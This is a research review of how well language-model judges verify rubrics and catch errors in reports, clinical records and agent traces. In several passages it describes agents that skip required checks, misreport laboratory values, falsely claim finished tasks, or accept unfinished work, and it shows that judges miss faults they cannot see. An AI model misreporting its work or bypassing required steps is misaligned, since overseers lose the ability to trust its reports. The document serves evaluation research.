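A good rubric still needs a judge that applies it correctly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability on its own. Judges saw one output and one criterion at a time and decided whether the output met the criterion. The 2,458 items covered long research reports and records of coding agents at work. Two groups of people independently labelled every item, agreed on 90.4% and rechecked the rest. The researchers had removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so vague wording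 can't explain many of the judges' mistakes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge of research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best judge of coding records, with 89.4%. Measured against the final labels, the human labels averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding records, so the best models apply clear criteria about as well as trained people. Weaker models did much worse on the coding records, which were about seven times as long as the reports.

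Peng and colleagues read the leading models' mistakes and found two main kinds. Judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, and sometimes added requirements that the criterion did not contain. In an example adapted from a real case, a coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys or mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but mentioned the rule. The criterion was that the assistant should not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge passed the response because it kept the key secret, which was a different requirement.

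These mistakes accumulate on a checklist. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its mistakes are independent. If an answer must pass every criterion, one that meets all ten on a checklist would have only a 35% chance of passing. Published balanced accuracies don't show how many of a judge's mistakes are wrong rejections, so a developer would have to measure that separately.

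The results also limit Asgari and colleagues' claim that the choice of judge hardly matters. Their three judges were all Claude models, which gave the same answer to at least 97% of the checks on short security reports. In Peng and colleagues' tests, judges from different companies made mostly different mistakes. For GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, the sets of wrong verdicts overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding agents, often treating optional conditions as compulsory, but more lenient than Claude with research reports. Clear criteria reduce the influence of a judge's own standards but don't remove it. Farrow and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini agreed on 88% of criteria written for a particular question but on only 71% of general ones.

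Stricter instructions did not reliably improve accuracy. On the coding records, a prompt requiring explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Giving the judge four or five criteria at once saved money but made every tested model less accurate on these records, often by more than ten points. Taking the majority of three to five verdicts helped, but more votes added little because they could not correct mistakes that a judge made every time.

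### FBI's rubrics compared with later ones

In FBI, GPT-4-Turbo missed more errors when it had a rubric, but those prompts also used a three-point scale. Later studies suggest that the scale was partly responsible for the missed errors. Asgari and colleagues had Sonnet score security reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities. Of the reports that left out a weakness, 96% passed when the pass mark was 3, 58% when it was 4 and none when it was 5. The judge gave these reports lower scores, but whether that counted as catching the error depended on the pass mark. A pass mark of 5 was not a good choice either, because only 56% of correct reports got a 5.

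FBI also tested a weak kind of rubric that described general qualities and left the judge to work out which facts to check. GPT-4.1's poor results with OpenRubrics suggest that broad criteria can do some harm even without a coarse scale, although that comparison was with another rubric rather than with no rubric. FBI's result is therefore weak evidence against criteria that name the fact to check. Such criteria improved detection in both the medical and the security tests.

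The way a judge turns criteria into a verdict can also reverse a rubric's apparent effect. A coarse scale makes the judge miss more errors, while requiring every check to pass makes it miss fewer, because small faults then count as failures. The ten-check rubric for RAGTruth led to fewer misses than no rubric, but it did much worse after counting false alarms as well. On the same combined measure, FBI's rubric did slightly better than the plain prompt, even though it led to more misses.

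## Whether reference answers and source records help

A judge that is given the correct answer has less to work out. Suppose a question asks what a borrower will owe after three years on a $10,000 loan at 6% interest, compounded annually, and an answer gives $11,800. Without the correct figure, the judge has to notice that the answer used simple interest, or calculate the $11,910.16 itself. If the figure is in its prompt, the judge only has to see that the two numbers differ.

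With a source record, such as a patient's file or a log of an agent's actions, the judge can also check for errors by comparison instead of relying on memory, but it still has to work out which parts of the record matter.

In FBI, judges missed fewer errors when they had a reference answer, but the reference was the same answer before the errors were added. Other experiments have used independent references, wrong references and incomplete records.

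### When the judge cannot answer the question itself

BFF-Bench is a set of 160 business and finance questions with reference answers written by experts. Its creators added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. GPT-4 had written the MT-Bench references, and the researchers corrected 15 of the 40 that were wrong or inconsistent. Six models answered all 200 questions, so the errors were natural rather than injected, and three analysts graded each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then graded the answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with the human reference.

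The researchers measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. If $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which judge and analysts agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The human reference generally made little difference on questions that a judge had answered correctly itself, but it mattered a great deal on the others. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.14 when the reference was its own answer to a question it had got wrong. A human reference could also make Qwen2.5-7B a better judge than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly and Qwen only 46%. These results fit the explanation that judges miss errors because they lack knowledge. An average over all questions hides the effect when the judge can answer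 most of them.

The analysts also had the human references, and their guidelines required them to grade as if these were correct. A judge with the same reference would therefore agree with the analysts even where the reference was wrong. Each finance reference was checked at least twice, so this is a small worry, but it slightly favours the human references.

A reference's correctness mattered more than who wrote it. References that GPT-4o wrote and people checked worked nearly as well as human-written ones, so a developer could have a model draft the references and pay people only to verify them.

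### Wrong and incomplete references

The BFF-Bench team also edited the human references to make them wrong while keeping their style. They told judges in the prompt that the reference was always correct, and the judges rejected a very high share of correct answers. Giving judges the reference answer to an unrelated question did not have this effect, so a slightly wrong reference was worse than an irrelevant one or none at all.

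GPT-4o sometimes rejected the incorrect reference answer. In one case, the reference contained a mix-up between annuities and individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o identified the mistake and passed the correct answer, despite the instruction.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested what judges do when the reference answer conflicts with what they know, by replacing the name in the reference with an incorrect one. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and the altered reference is "Sydney", a judge that follows the reference should pass "Sydney" and fail "Canberra". Across a broad set of judge models, grading became much less reliable with the altered references because the judges fell back on what they already knew. Common changes to the prompt did not fix this.

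The judges in the first experiment mostly followed wrong references, while those in the second often disregarded them, probably because of what the judges knew. A judge that knows Australia's capital has a reason to reject "Sydney", but one that can't solve a finance problem has no answer of its own to compare with the reference. The first experiment also counted following a wrong reference as a mistake, whereas the second counted it as correct. Overruling the reference helps a developer whose answer key contains an error, but it makes the judge reject correct answers when the reference contains a fact newer than the judge's training data, such as the name of a company's new chief executive.

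A correct reference can also mislead a judge, because many questions have several good answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges given only references mark down correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several judges can't remove this error, because they all share it.

References helped judges on questions with a single right answer, but not on summaries. Kumar and colleagues asked judges to find errors in a summary after giving them the news article, a correct reference summary, both, or neither. With the article, a larger share of the judges' complaints pointed to real errors, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Judges that saw only the reference did no better than judges that saw neither, with a balanced accuracy of 0.552 compared with 0.565. Two good summaries of an article can select different facts, so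 a judge that treats one as the standard may object to true statements in the other.

### How much of the source a judge needs

When the judges in the same study saw only the most relevant 11% of the source, they still found 98% of the errors they had found with the full text. Mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered their performance by only 2 to 5 percentage points. However, giving them a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A developer whose search tool retrieves the wrong passage may therefore get more false alarms.

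With the right source, a much smaller program can do the comparison. Kumar and colleagues built a checker around a small model that only estimates whether one statement follows from another. In text based on a source, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it was close to chance on summaries, whose wording often differs from the article's.

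Missing evidence can do more damage when a system acts on the judge's complaints. In another of their experiments, a model wrote answers that had to obey certain constraints, then revised them using feedback from a judge that could not see the task. The share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%. It was 87% when the model was told to revise without feedback, and 90% when the model was given an exact list of the constraints it had broken. Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but the damage was nearly as great when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, which could easily happen if the constraints were in a system prompt. On arithmetic problems, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

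### Why no judge can detect a fault outside its view

For AI agents, the most important evidence is often the record of what they did. A customer-support agent can refund an order without checking that the customer is eligible, then send the same reply it would have sent after a proper check. No judge, however capable, can tell from the reply alone whether the agent checked.

The proof is short. Let $a$ be a clean run, $a^*$ its faulty copy, and $V(x)$ the part of run $x$ that the judge sees. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the judge flags a run when it sees $v$. If the fault leaves the view unchanged, then $V(a^*)=V(a)$, and the expected difference between its flags is

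$$\mathbb{E}[F(a^*)-F(a)]=p(V(a^*))-p(V(a))=0.$$

A stronger model or a stricter rubric changes $p$, but the new $p$ applies equally to both runs. Verdicts on a single pair may differ by chance, but the differences average out to zero. The argument does not cover a judge that can get information from outside its view, for instance by querying the refund system.

It also limits the overall score. If a share $s$ of the faults leave the view unchanged, and $\Delta_{\text{seen}}$ is the paired discrimination on the rest, then the expected overall value is

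$$\Delta=(1-s)\,\Delta_{\text{seen}}\le 1-s.$$

### A judge that flagged faults it could not see

Mohammadi tested this with a simulated support desk. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's reply unchanged: fetching the order again instead of the refund policy, looking up the policy for an invented product, skipping the eligibility check, and refunding an unauthorised amount. In the other two, the agent stopped early or added an invented promise to its reply.

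Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter judge, was given only the customer's request and the reply. For each kind of fault that could not be detected from these alone, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty replies. But it flagged the clean originals just as often, so its paired discrimination on these faults was zero.

The apparent catch rate depended on which customers' cases contained the fault. The judge tended to flag replies that granted refunds, including 13 of 17 clean runs with a full-price refund. It flagged none of 50 clean runs in which the agent passed the case to a person because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. So it seemed better at catching faults that occur only when a refund is due. When Mohammadi later repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the catch rates on the four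 kinds of fault fell to between 20% and 26%, even though the judge's evidence had not changed.

Across all six kinds of fault, the two members of 151 of the 251 pairs looked identical to this judge. By the formula above, even a perfect judge of replies could score no more than about 0.40. This judge scored 0.16, all of it from the two kinds of fault that changed the reply.

When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of the faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. Both the view and the instructions had changed, however, so Mohammadi ran all four combinations. These are the paired discriminations on faults that left the reply unchanged:

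| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Sees every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

No instruction helped unless the judge was shown the steps, in which case the instruction to check each one raised the score by 0.31. The judge caught refunds with a skipped check or a wrong amount even without that instruction. The gain came from catching calls that were pointless or used an invented product code, which a judge assessing only the customer's outcome could reasonably ignore.

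Showing the judge every step did not make it check the agent's reply against them. One altered reply said the agent had also cancelled the customer's subscription, though nothing in the record mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented sentences of this kind in the test, the judge flagged one, an apology that promised a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but it flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. In 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

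### 416 faulty clinical records

Ghafouri applied the same paired design to agents that work in patient records, where the faults could do more harm. The tasks came from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 physician-written tasks on a simulated hospital system, and 15 new tasks were added about replacing potassium or magnesium. An agent can look up a patient's laboratory results, record measurements, and order drugs, tests or referrals. Six open-weight judges assessed 416 faulty runs, their clean originals and the harmless edits, giving 32,112 verdicts.

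The judges were tested with four views of the evidence. The first contained only the task and the agent's final answer. The second added the agent's tool calls, which are its requests for data and its orders. The third added the hospital system's responses, including the actual laboratory results, and the fourth added the agent's reasoning. The table gives the averages for the six judges when they were told to check each step.

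| The judge sees | Discrimination, answer unchanged | Discrimination, answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus system responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Only the zero for faults that left the answer unchanged follows from the proof, because the other faults changed the text given to the judge. Those faults can still be undetectable without the right evidence. For example, a false potassium level can look as plausible as the true one, and a judge with no laboratory result has nothing to compare it with.

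When the judges could see everything, their overall discrimination was 0.75. After the tool calls, adding the system's responses produced the largest single gain, 0.39. Judging by the false alarms, most of that gain came from flagging fewer sound runs rather than catching more faults. A judge that sees an order for potassium but not the patient's potassium level can't tell whether the order is justified, and these judges often flagged such orders.

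Different instructions changed discrimination by no more than 0.10 when the evidence stayed the same. One set of instructions was a clinical safety checklist, so in this case a rubric had much less effect than the evidence. Harmless edits also had little effect on verdicts.

Showing the judge the agent's reasoning did not improve discrimination overall, and it reduced discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. Ghafouri did not test why. Perhaps an agent that misreads a laboratory result bases its explanation on the misreading, and the judge accepts the explanation instead of checking the result.

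Even with the full record, misreported values were the hardest faults for the judges, whose discrimination was 0.45. Wrong patients, doses, units and codes were much easier, at 0.83 to 0.93. These faults put a wrong value in an order, where the judge can compare it directly with the task or the record. The dose results are based on only 18 faults, and almost all the clean medication orders came from scripts rather than real agents.

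Some judges noticed a misreported value but still rated the run safe. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts of "safe", and nine of the explanations acknowledged that the value contradicted the patient's record. In these cases the judge had enough evidence but needed a rule that a contradiction makes a run unsafe. The review was exploratory and small, so the share could be quite different in a larger sample.

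Medical training did not help either. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 tuned for medicine, had lower discrimination than the general model of the same size (0.73 compared with 0.81). It also passed four of the nine runs in which the dose was ten times too high, an error the other five judges caught every time.

Even the best of these judges would give many false warnings in ordinary use. Only 25% of its warnings would be correct if 1 in 100 runs were faulty, and 63% if 5 in 100 were.

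### Adding a rule-based checker

Finding some of these faults doesn't require a language model. Ghafouri also wrote a program that compares each run with the full patient record. It checks that the patient is the right one, that the agent looked up the required results, that doses and reported values are correct, and that the agent submitted the orders it claimed to have made. The table compares the program's catch rates with those of the benchmark's grader, which has the correct answers, and with those of the six judges' majority verdict.

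| Injected fault | Copies | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
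| False claim to have finished | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted every run with a skipped check because it evaluates answers and orders, not how the agent reached them. The checker missed every wrong code and most wrong units, which the judges as a group always caught, but it found twice as many misreported values as they did. Together, the checker and the majority of judges caught 97% of the faults without using the benchmark's answers.

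The 95% figure for skipped checks is less impressive than it looks. The six judges also caught 95% on average, but their discrimination on this fault was at most 0.74, so they must have flagged at least a fifth of the clean originals too.

The 97% raises a similar question about false alarms. The study included only clean runs that had passed the checker, so none of them could produce a false alarm. However, among 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted, the checker flagged only nine (1.5%). In those nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that would justify that decision. So the checker probably adds few false alarms on these tasks. The harder problem is that someone has to write the rules. Here the same person wrote the rules and chose the faults, and a checker for a less orderly job would probably miss more faults.

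### Facts missing from the answer

Even a complete source may not help a judge notice what an answer leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note to check against it. They had removed a fact from 293 notes and added or altered one in another 202. Across eight versions of the judge's instructions and scoring, the paired AUROC was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63, close to chance, for omissions. Asking whether anything was missing made judges flag complete notes more often too. The researchers suggest that an omission leaves the judge with no text to examine. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each was in the note. On a held-out set of notes, this raised the paired AUROC for omissions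 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.65 for the best ordinary judge in any of three runs. When judging single notes, the method caught 24.6% of omissions and flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that told the judge to follow the same procedure, with more room to reason, caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%, so both methods still missed most omissions.

### Facts missing from the record

A source record can have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested what happens when a judge relies on such a record, using the internet's published technical standards. When a new standard replaces an old one, the publisher notes this in an index. The researchers took 48 replacements and wrote incorrect answers that cited the old standard after it had been replaced. As controls, they wrote correct answers that cited the new standard, the old one before it was replaced, or an old standard that a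 newer one had updated but not replaced. Judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents and, in most conditions, a line from the index.

With a correct index, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. A simple lookup would have caught all 48, so the judges added nothing here. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the index, so it listed the old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught, counting only complaints that gave the right reason.

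| Judge | No index | Index lists "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | Index labelled unverified | Warning that index is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete index than with no index, although it could still have worked out the replacement from the two documents. The drop appeared again when the researchers removed a second random half of the entries, which overlapped with the first. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true, but judges given it still missed most of the errors that the incomplete index had made them miss. These judges followed the record, while those in *Judging Against the Reference* often went against theirs. Prior knowledge may again explain the difference,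 since few models will be as confident about the status of an obscure technical standard as about a famous name.

Warning the judges that the index was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. Claude had lost only eight catches, so its recovery was not statistically significant. But the judges' false alarms also returned. With the incomplete index and no warning, GPT-5.5 never objected to a standard that was merely updated. With the warning, it objected to 8 of 48, the same number as when it had no index. Some of these objections are defensible, since a few of the updates introduced a new version of the standard. Still, the judges seem to have stopped using the index rather than weighing it against the documents.

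An incomplete record can still be worth having if it has few enough gaps. Suppose a share $r$ of replacements is missing, and Gemini catches every error that the index covers and 1 in 24 of the rest, with no false alarms on updates. Subtracting false alarms from catches then gives

$$1-\tfrac{23}{24}\,r.$$

Gemini scored 0.77 on the same measure without the index. The index therefore helps Gemini as long as fewer than about 24% of the replacements are missing from it. For GPT-5.5, which caught 9 of the 24 errors the index didn't cover, the limit is about 33%. These limits are rough because they are based on few cases and weight missed replacements and false alarms equally.

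In nearly all of the misses, the judge made no complaint. In a further run, the researchers let judges report conflicts between the index and the documents. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 affected errors, so it had apparently detected many of the conflicts it hadn't reported before. The other three judges used the option three times at most.

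## Whether stronger and reasoning-trained judges close the gap

The five judges in FBI date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models miss far fewer errors on some tests. When nine models graded Sun and colleagues' flawed mathematics solutions, Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to far fewer of them than OpenAI's o1 did. On other tests, using a better judge makes almost no difference, or an old one ties for first place.

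Miss rates can only be compared within a single test, so FBI's rates and those from Khan and colleagues' 2026 extension to images don't form a trend. *MAWILE* (2026) extends FBI's idea to edits of the judge's own instructions, but it isn't a rerun of FBI's 2,400 answers either.

### Newer and costlier judges on the same test

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices, a rough guide to strength, differed 10- to 17-fold. On one set of natural errors, the choice of judge changed balanced accuracy by only about 0.02, while showing the judge the source text raised it by about 0.2. Other studies also found that the choice of judge mattered less than other factors. Larger or medically trained models were not reliably better at judging Ghafouri's clinical records, and when the criteria named the facts to check, a 14-billion-parameter judge came within 0.04 of GPT-4.1.

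The choice of judge can matter much more when the judge can see the evidence. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four current models review 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*, then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article and had the models review them again. The worst model detected 17% of the flaws and the best 60.5%. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the original articles, and another did so for all of them. These may not all be false alarms, since a published article may well need revision, but a reviewer that makes the same recommendation for every article doesn't help an editor choose between them.

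Agent records remain difficult for strong judges. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges gave a sound research record or report a higher score than a copy with a fault. The best judges did so in 45.7% to 54.5% of cases. Ties counted as failures, so a result near 50% is better than it looks, but about half the faults still did not lower the score.

Dev and colleagues at RAND found no judge that was reliable on every test. In one test, they altered 16 records of agents responding to harmful requests so that the agent broke the rubric, and 16 others so that the agent followed it.

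| Judge | Violations caught | Acceptable records passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the four judges, tied for first with Llama 4 Maverick, which cost a fraction as much as the others. Opus missed more violations, and Gemini rejected more acceptable records. But Opus trailed the leaders by only three records. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it drafted the edits, although people then rewrote many of them.

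The same caution applies to the study's finding that a judge can be steady on one task and erratic on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy varied most across the tests on student essays (a standard deviation of 17 percentage points) and least across those on harmful requests (11), and Gemini's pattern was the reverse. Each test had ten samples. A judge with a true accuracy of 80% would show a standard deviation of

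$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{10}}\approx 0.13,$$

or 13 points, from luck alone. The study gives good reason to test a judge on the task it will be used for, but not to rank these four.

### Size and generation among small judges

*SLMJury* has far more data, with almost 65,000 verdicts for each judge and setting. It tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on eight sets of questions. The errors occurred naturally in the answers of two models, one of which also served as a judge. Every judge saw the correct answer. Each judge gave its verdict either in at most ten tokens or after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

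| Parameters (Qwen2.5 / Qwen3) | Qwen2.5, quick | Qwen2.5, reasoned | Qwen3, quick | Qwen3, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 / 1.7 billion | 73.9 | 79.9 | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| 3 / 4 billion | 77.7 | 76.9 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| 7 / 8 billion | 77.5 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| 14 billion (Qwen3 only) | | | 89.5 | 87.9 |

Qwen3 judges were 10 to 12 points better than Qwen2.5 judges at quick verdicts. Size mattered less, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge beat the 4-billion-parameter one by only 2 points. Reasoning nearly erased the difference between generations for the largest pair, mainly because Qwen2.5-7B had been poor at quick verdicts on common-sense questions.

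Accuracy again makes a lenient judge look better than it is, because most of the answers may be right. One of the two models that wrote them solved 95% of the grade-school mathematics problems.

Of the three best judges' mistakes, 60–65% were wrong answers accepted, and how lenient that makes them depends on how many answers were wrong. Let $e$ be the share of verdicts that are mistaken, $s$ the share of mistakes that are wrong answers accepted, and $w$ the share of answers that are wrong. Then

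$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{s\,e}{w},\qquad \text{false alarm rate}=\frac{(1-s)\,e}{1-w}.$$

With $e=0.105$ and $s=0.625$, which are close to the best judges' figures, and an assumed $w=0.25$, the judge would miss 26% of the wrong answers and reject only 5% of the right ones when given the correct answer in its prompt.

Instructions could make the weaker judges even more lenient or strict. A prompt to be lenient and give partial credit lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's quick verdicts by 10 points, but Qwen3-14B's by only 0.1. A prompt to be strict lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, by 12 points when it reasoned at length, because it began to mark correct answers as wrong.

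Larger judges also tend to err toward acceptance on some tasks. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on recordings of agents operating computers, in which the failures were the agents' own rather than injected. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one for the strongest. Every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as finished. Strength isn't the only influence, though, since the few strict judges included both GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's much cheaper Claude Haiku.

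### Reasoning-trained judges

In *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), judges choose between correct and wrong answers to hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so judges could not rely on differences in style between models. GPT-4o did little better than chance with a plain prompt. The best judge in the original tests, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, chose correctly about 75% of the time.

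*RM-Bench*, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), tested reward models, which usually return a score without an explanation. It paired correct answers with subtly wrong ones, and each answer appeared in three styles, from short and plain to long with headings and lists. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, leading reward models scored the correct answer higher 46.6% of the time on average, slightly worse than guessing. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested in both sets of results.

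To make a reasoning-trained judge, developers collect pairs of answers where they already know which is better. The model writes out its reasoning and a verdict several times for each pair, and training makes the attempts that ended in the right verdict more likely. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta built about 22,000 such pairs. For mathematics questions, the worse answer was a model's wrong solution. Ordinary requests have no single right answer, so a model slightly altered each request and answered the altered version, and that answer was used as the worse one for the original request. This second kind of pair resembles an injected error in that the developers know which answer is worse from how they made it.

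J1's training method compares each attempt with the others on the same pair. If the attempts earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, attempt $i$ gets a weight of

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation. Suppose six of eight attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The right attempts each get a weight of 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, so training discourages the rare mistake strongly. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that pair. Blatant faults therefore soon stop being useful for training, and a judge needs subtler ones to keep improving.

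A reward for the right verdict doesn't depend on the judge's reasons. A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, and training reinforces whatever argument it wrote when it was right. J1 adds a reward for choosing correctly with the answers in both orders, which makes guessing less rewarding, but this reward still doesn't depend on whether the judge found the error.

Meta's trained J1 judges did better on standard benchmarks than the Llama models they were built from. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reported larger gains on subtle errors with *RM-R1*, a judge that writes its own rubric for conversational requests and solves mathematics and programming problems itself before comparing the answers. On RM-Bench, its best version chose correctly 92% of the time in mathematics and 74% in code, compared with 73% and 63% for the best earlier models. The model underlying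 that version had already been trained to reason through mathematics, so the judge training cannot explain the whole gain.

Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning allow a closer comparison, because Phi-4-Reasoning is Phi-4 with extra training in reasoning, though not in judging. *SLMJury* includes both. Agreement in the table is a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

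| Test | Phi-4 | Phi-4-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, quick verdict | 89.6% | not tested |
| Right or wrong, after reasoning | 87.2% | 88.2% |
| Agreement with people on summaries | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Agreement with larger models on conversations | 0.22 | 0.57 |

The extra training raised accuracy after reasoning by one point, but the judge was still less accurate than Phi-4 giving quick verdicts. On conversations, the training greatly improved agreement with the reference scores, but those scores came from two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning may be a better judge of conversations, or it may just have come to resemble those models. On summaries, which people had scored, it did slightly worse.

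The judges in these results could see the correct answer, and comparing two final answers needs little thought. When Mittal and Arike's judges assessed rewritten steps without an answer key, the reasoning model o4-mini had the best paired discrimination. Reasoning seems most useful when the judge has something to work out. It doesn't guarantee that the judge will work it out, since o1, also a reasoning model, gave full marks to three-quarters of the flawed solutions in Sun and colleagues' test. Khan and colleagues also found that more reasoning at the time of judging isn't always better in pairwise comparison.

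### Does a judge have to be able to solve the task?

RM-R1's method assumes that solving a problem helps in judging answers to it. Gozel tested this assumption with a small probe in which two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote their own solutions to four programming tasks. Each model attempted each task three times, and a program ran each attempt on tests the model had not seen. The probe cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku.

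One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. The ranges (1, 2) and (2, 3) touch at 2, so they become (1, 3), but (1, 2) and (3, 4) should stay separate. Opus solved this task in one of its three attempts and Haiku in all three. In its two failed attempts, Opus made versions of the same mistake about which ranges touch. As a judge, Opus gave full marks to a program that merged (1, 2) with (3, 4) and cited the faulty line as a reason for the score.

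So Opus had read the right line and described correctly what it did. Telling it to read more carefully would not have helped, because it had misunderstood the task. The example also shows why a developer can't assume that a generally more capable model is the better judge of a particular task.

But three attempts per model is very few. Four of the six attempts at this task succeeded, including all three of Haiku's. If the two models were equally good at it, Haiku's three attempts would all be among the four successes one time in five. The judge made the same mistake in its solutions and its verdict, which is better evidence than the count.

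Sun and colleagues' judges could solve nearly all of the problems but still approved many flawed solutions, so being able to solve a problem isn't enough to make a judge reliable. The probe is therefore most useful as a warning. A judge that fails it probably shouldn't grade that task without a reference, but one that passes may still miss errors.

### Shortcuts to the right answer

A judge has a different problem when a solution contains no false statement but avoids the reasoning the question was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied solutions that reach the right answer by guessing, numerical search or fitting a formula from memory. A method counted as a shortcut only if it replaced an essential step and didn't properly establish the answer. Trying candidates is legitimate if the solution covers every possibility rather than stopping at the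 first one that fits.

The researchers had specialists with doctorates label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problems came from olympiad-level sources and Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The specialists called 35% of the solutions shortcuts. A panel of model judges saw each problem and solution without the reference answer. The false alarm rates and paired discrimination in the table are calculated from the published rates. Because the solutions aren't pairs, paired discrimination here means the catch rate minus the false alarm rate.

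| Subject | Shortcuts, by experts' labels | Shortcuts caught | Sound solutions flagged | Catches minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 46% | 76% | 17% | 0.59 |
| Physics | 27% | 58% | 10% | 0.48 |
| Chemistry | 33% | 44% | 24% | 0.20 |
| All | 35% | 61% | 17% | 0.44 |

The judges were poor at recognising shortcuts in chemistry. One likely reason is that a judge has to know how a proper derivation goes to tell that a solution has skipped it. These problems are near or beyond the limit of what the models can solve, and GPT-5.5 answered only 48% of the study's hard problems correctly. When a solution presents a formula as well known, a judge that couldn't derive the formula has no good way to tell whether the solver could.

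The kind of shortcut may also matter. Most chemistry shortcuts consisted of proposing a plausible compound and checking it against some of the data, which can look much like a real argument and is harder to notice than a numerical search in a mathematics solution.

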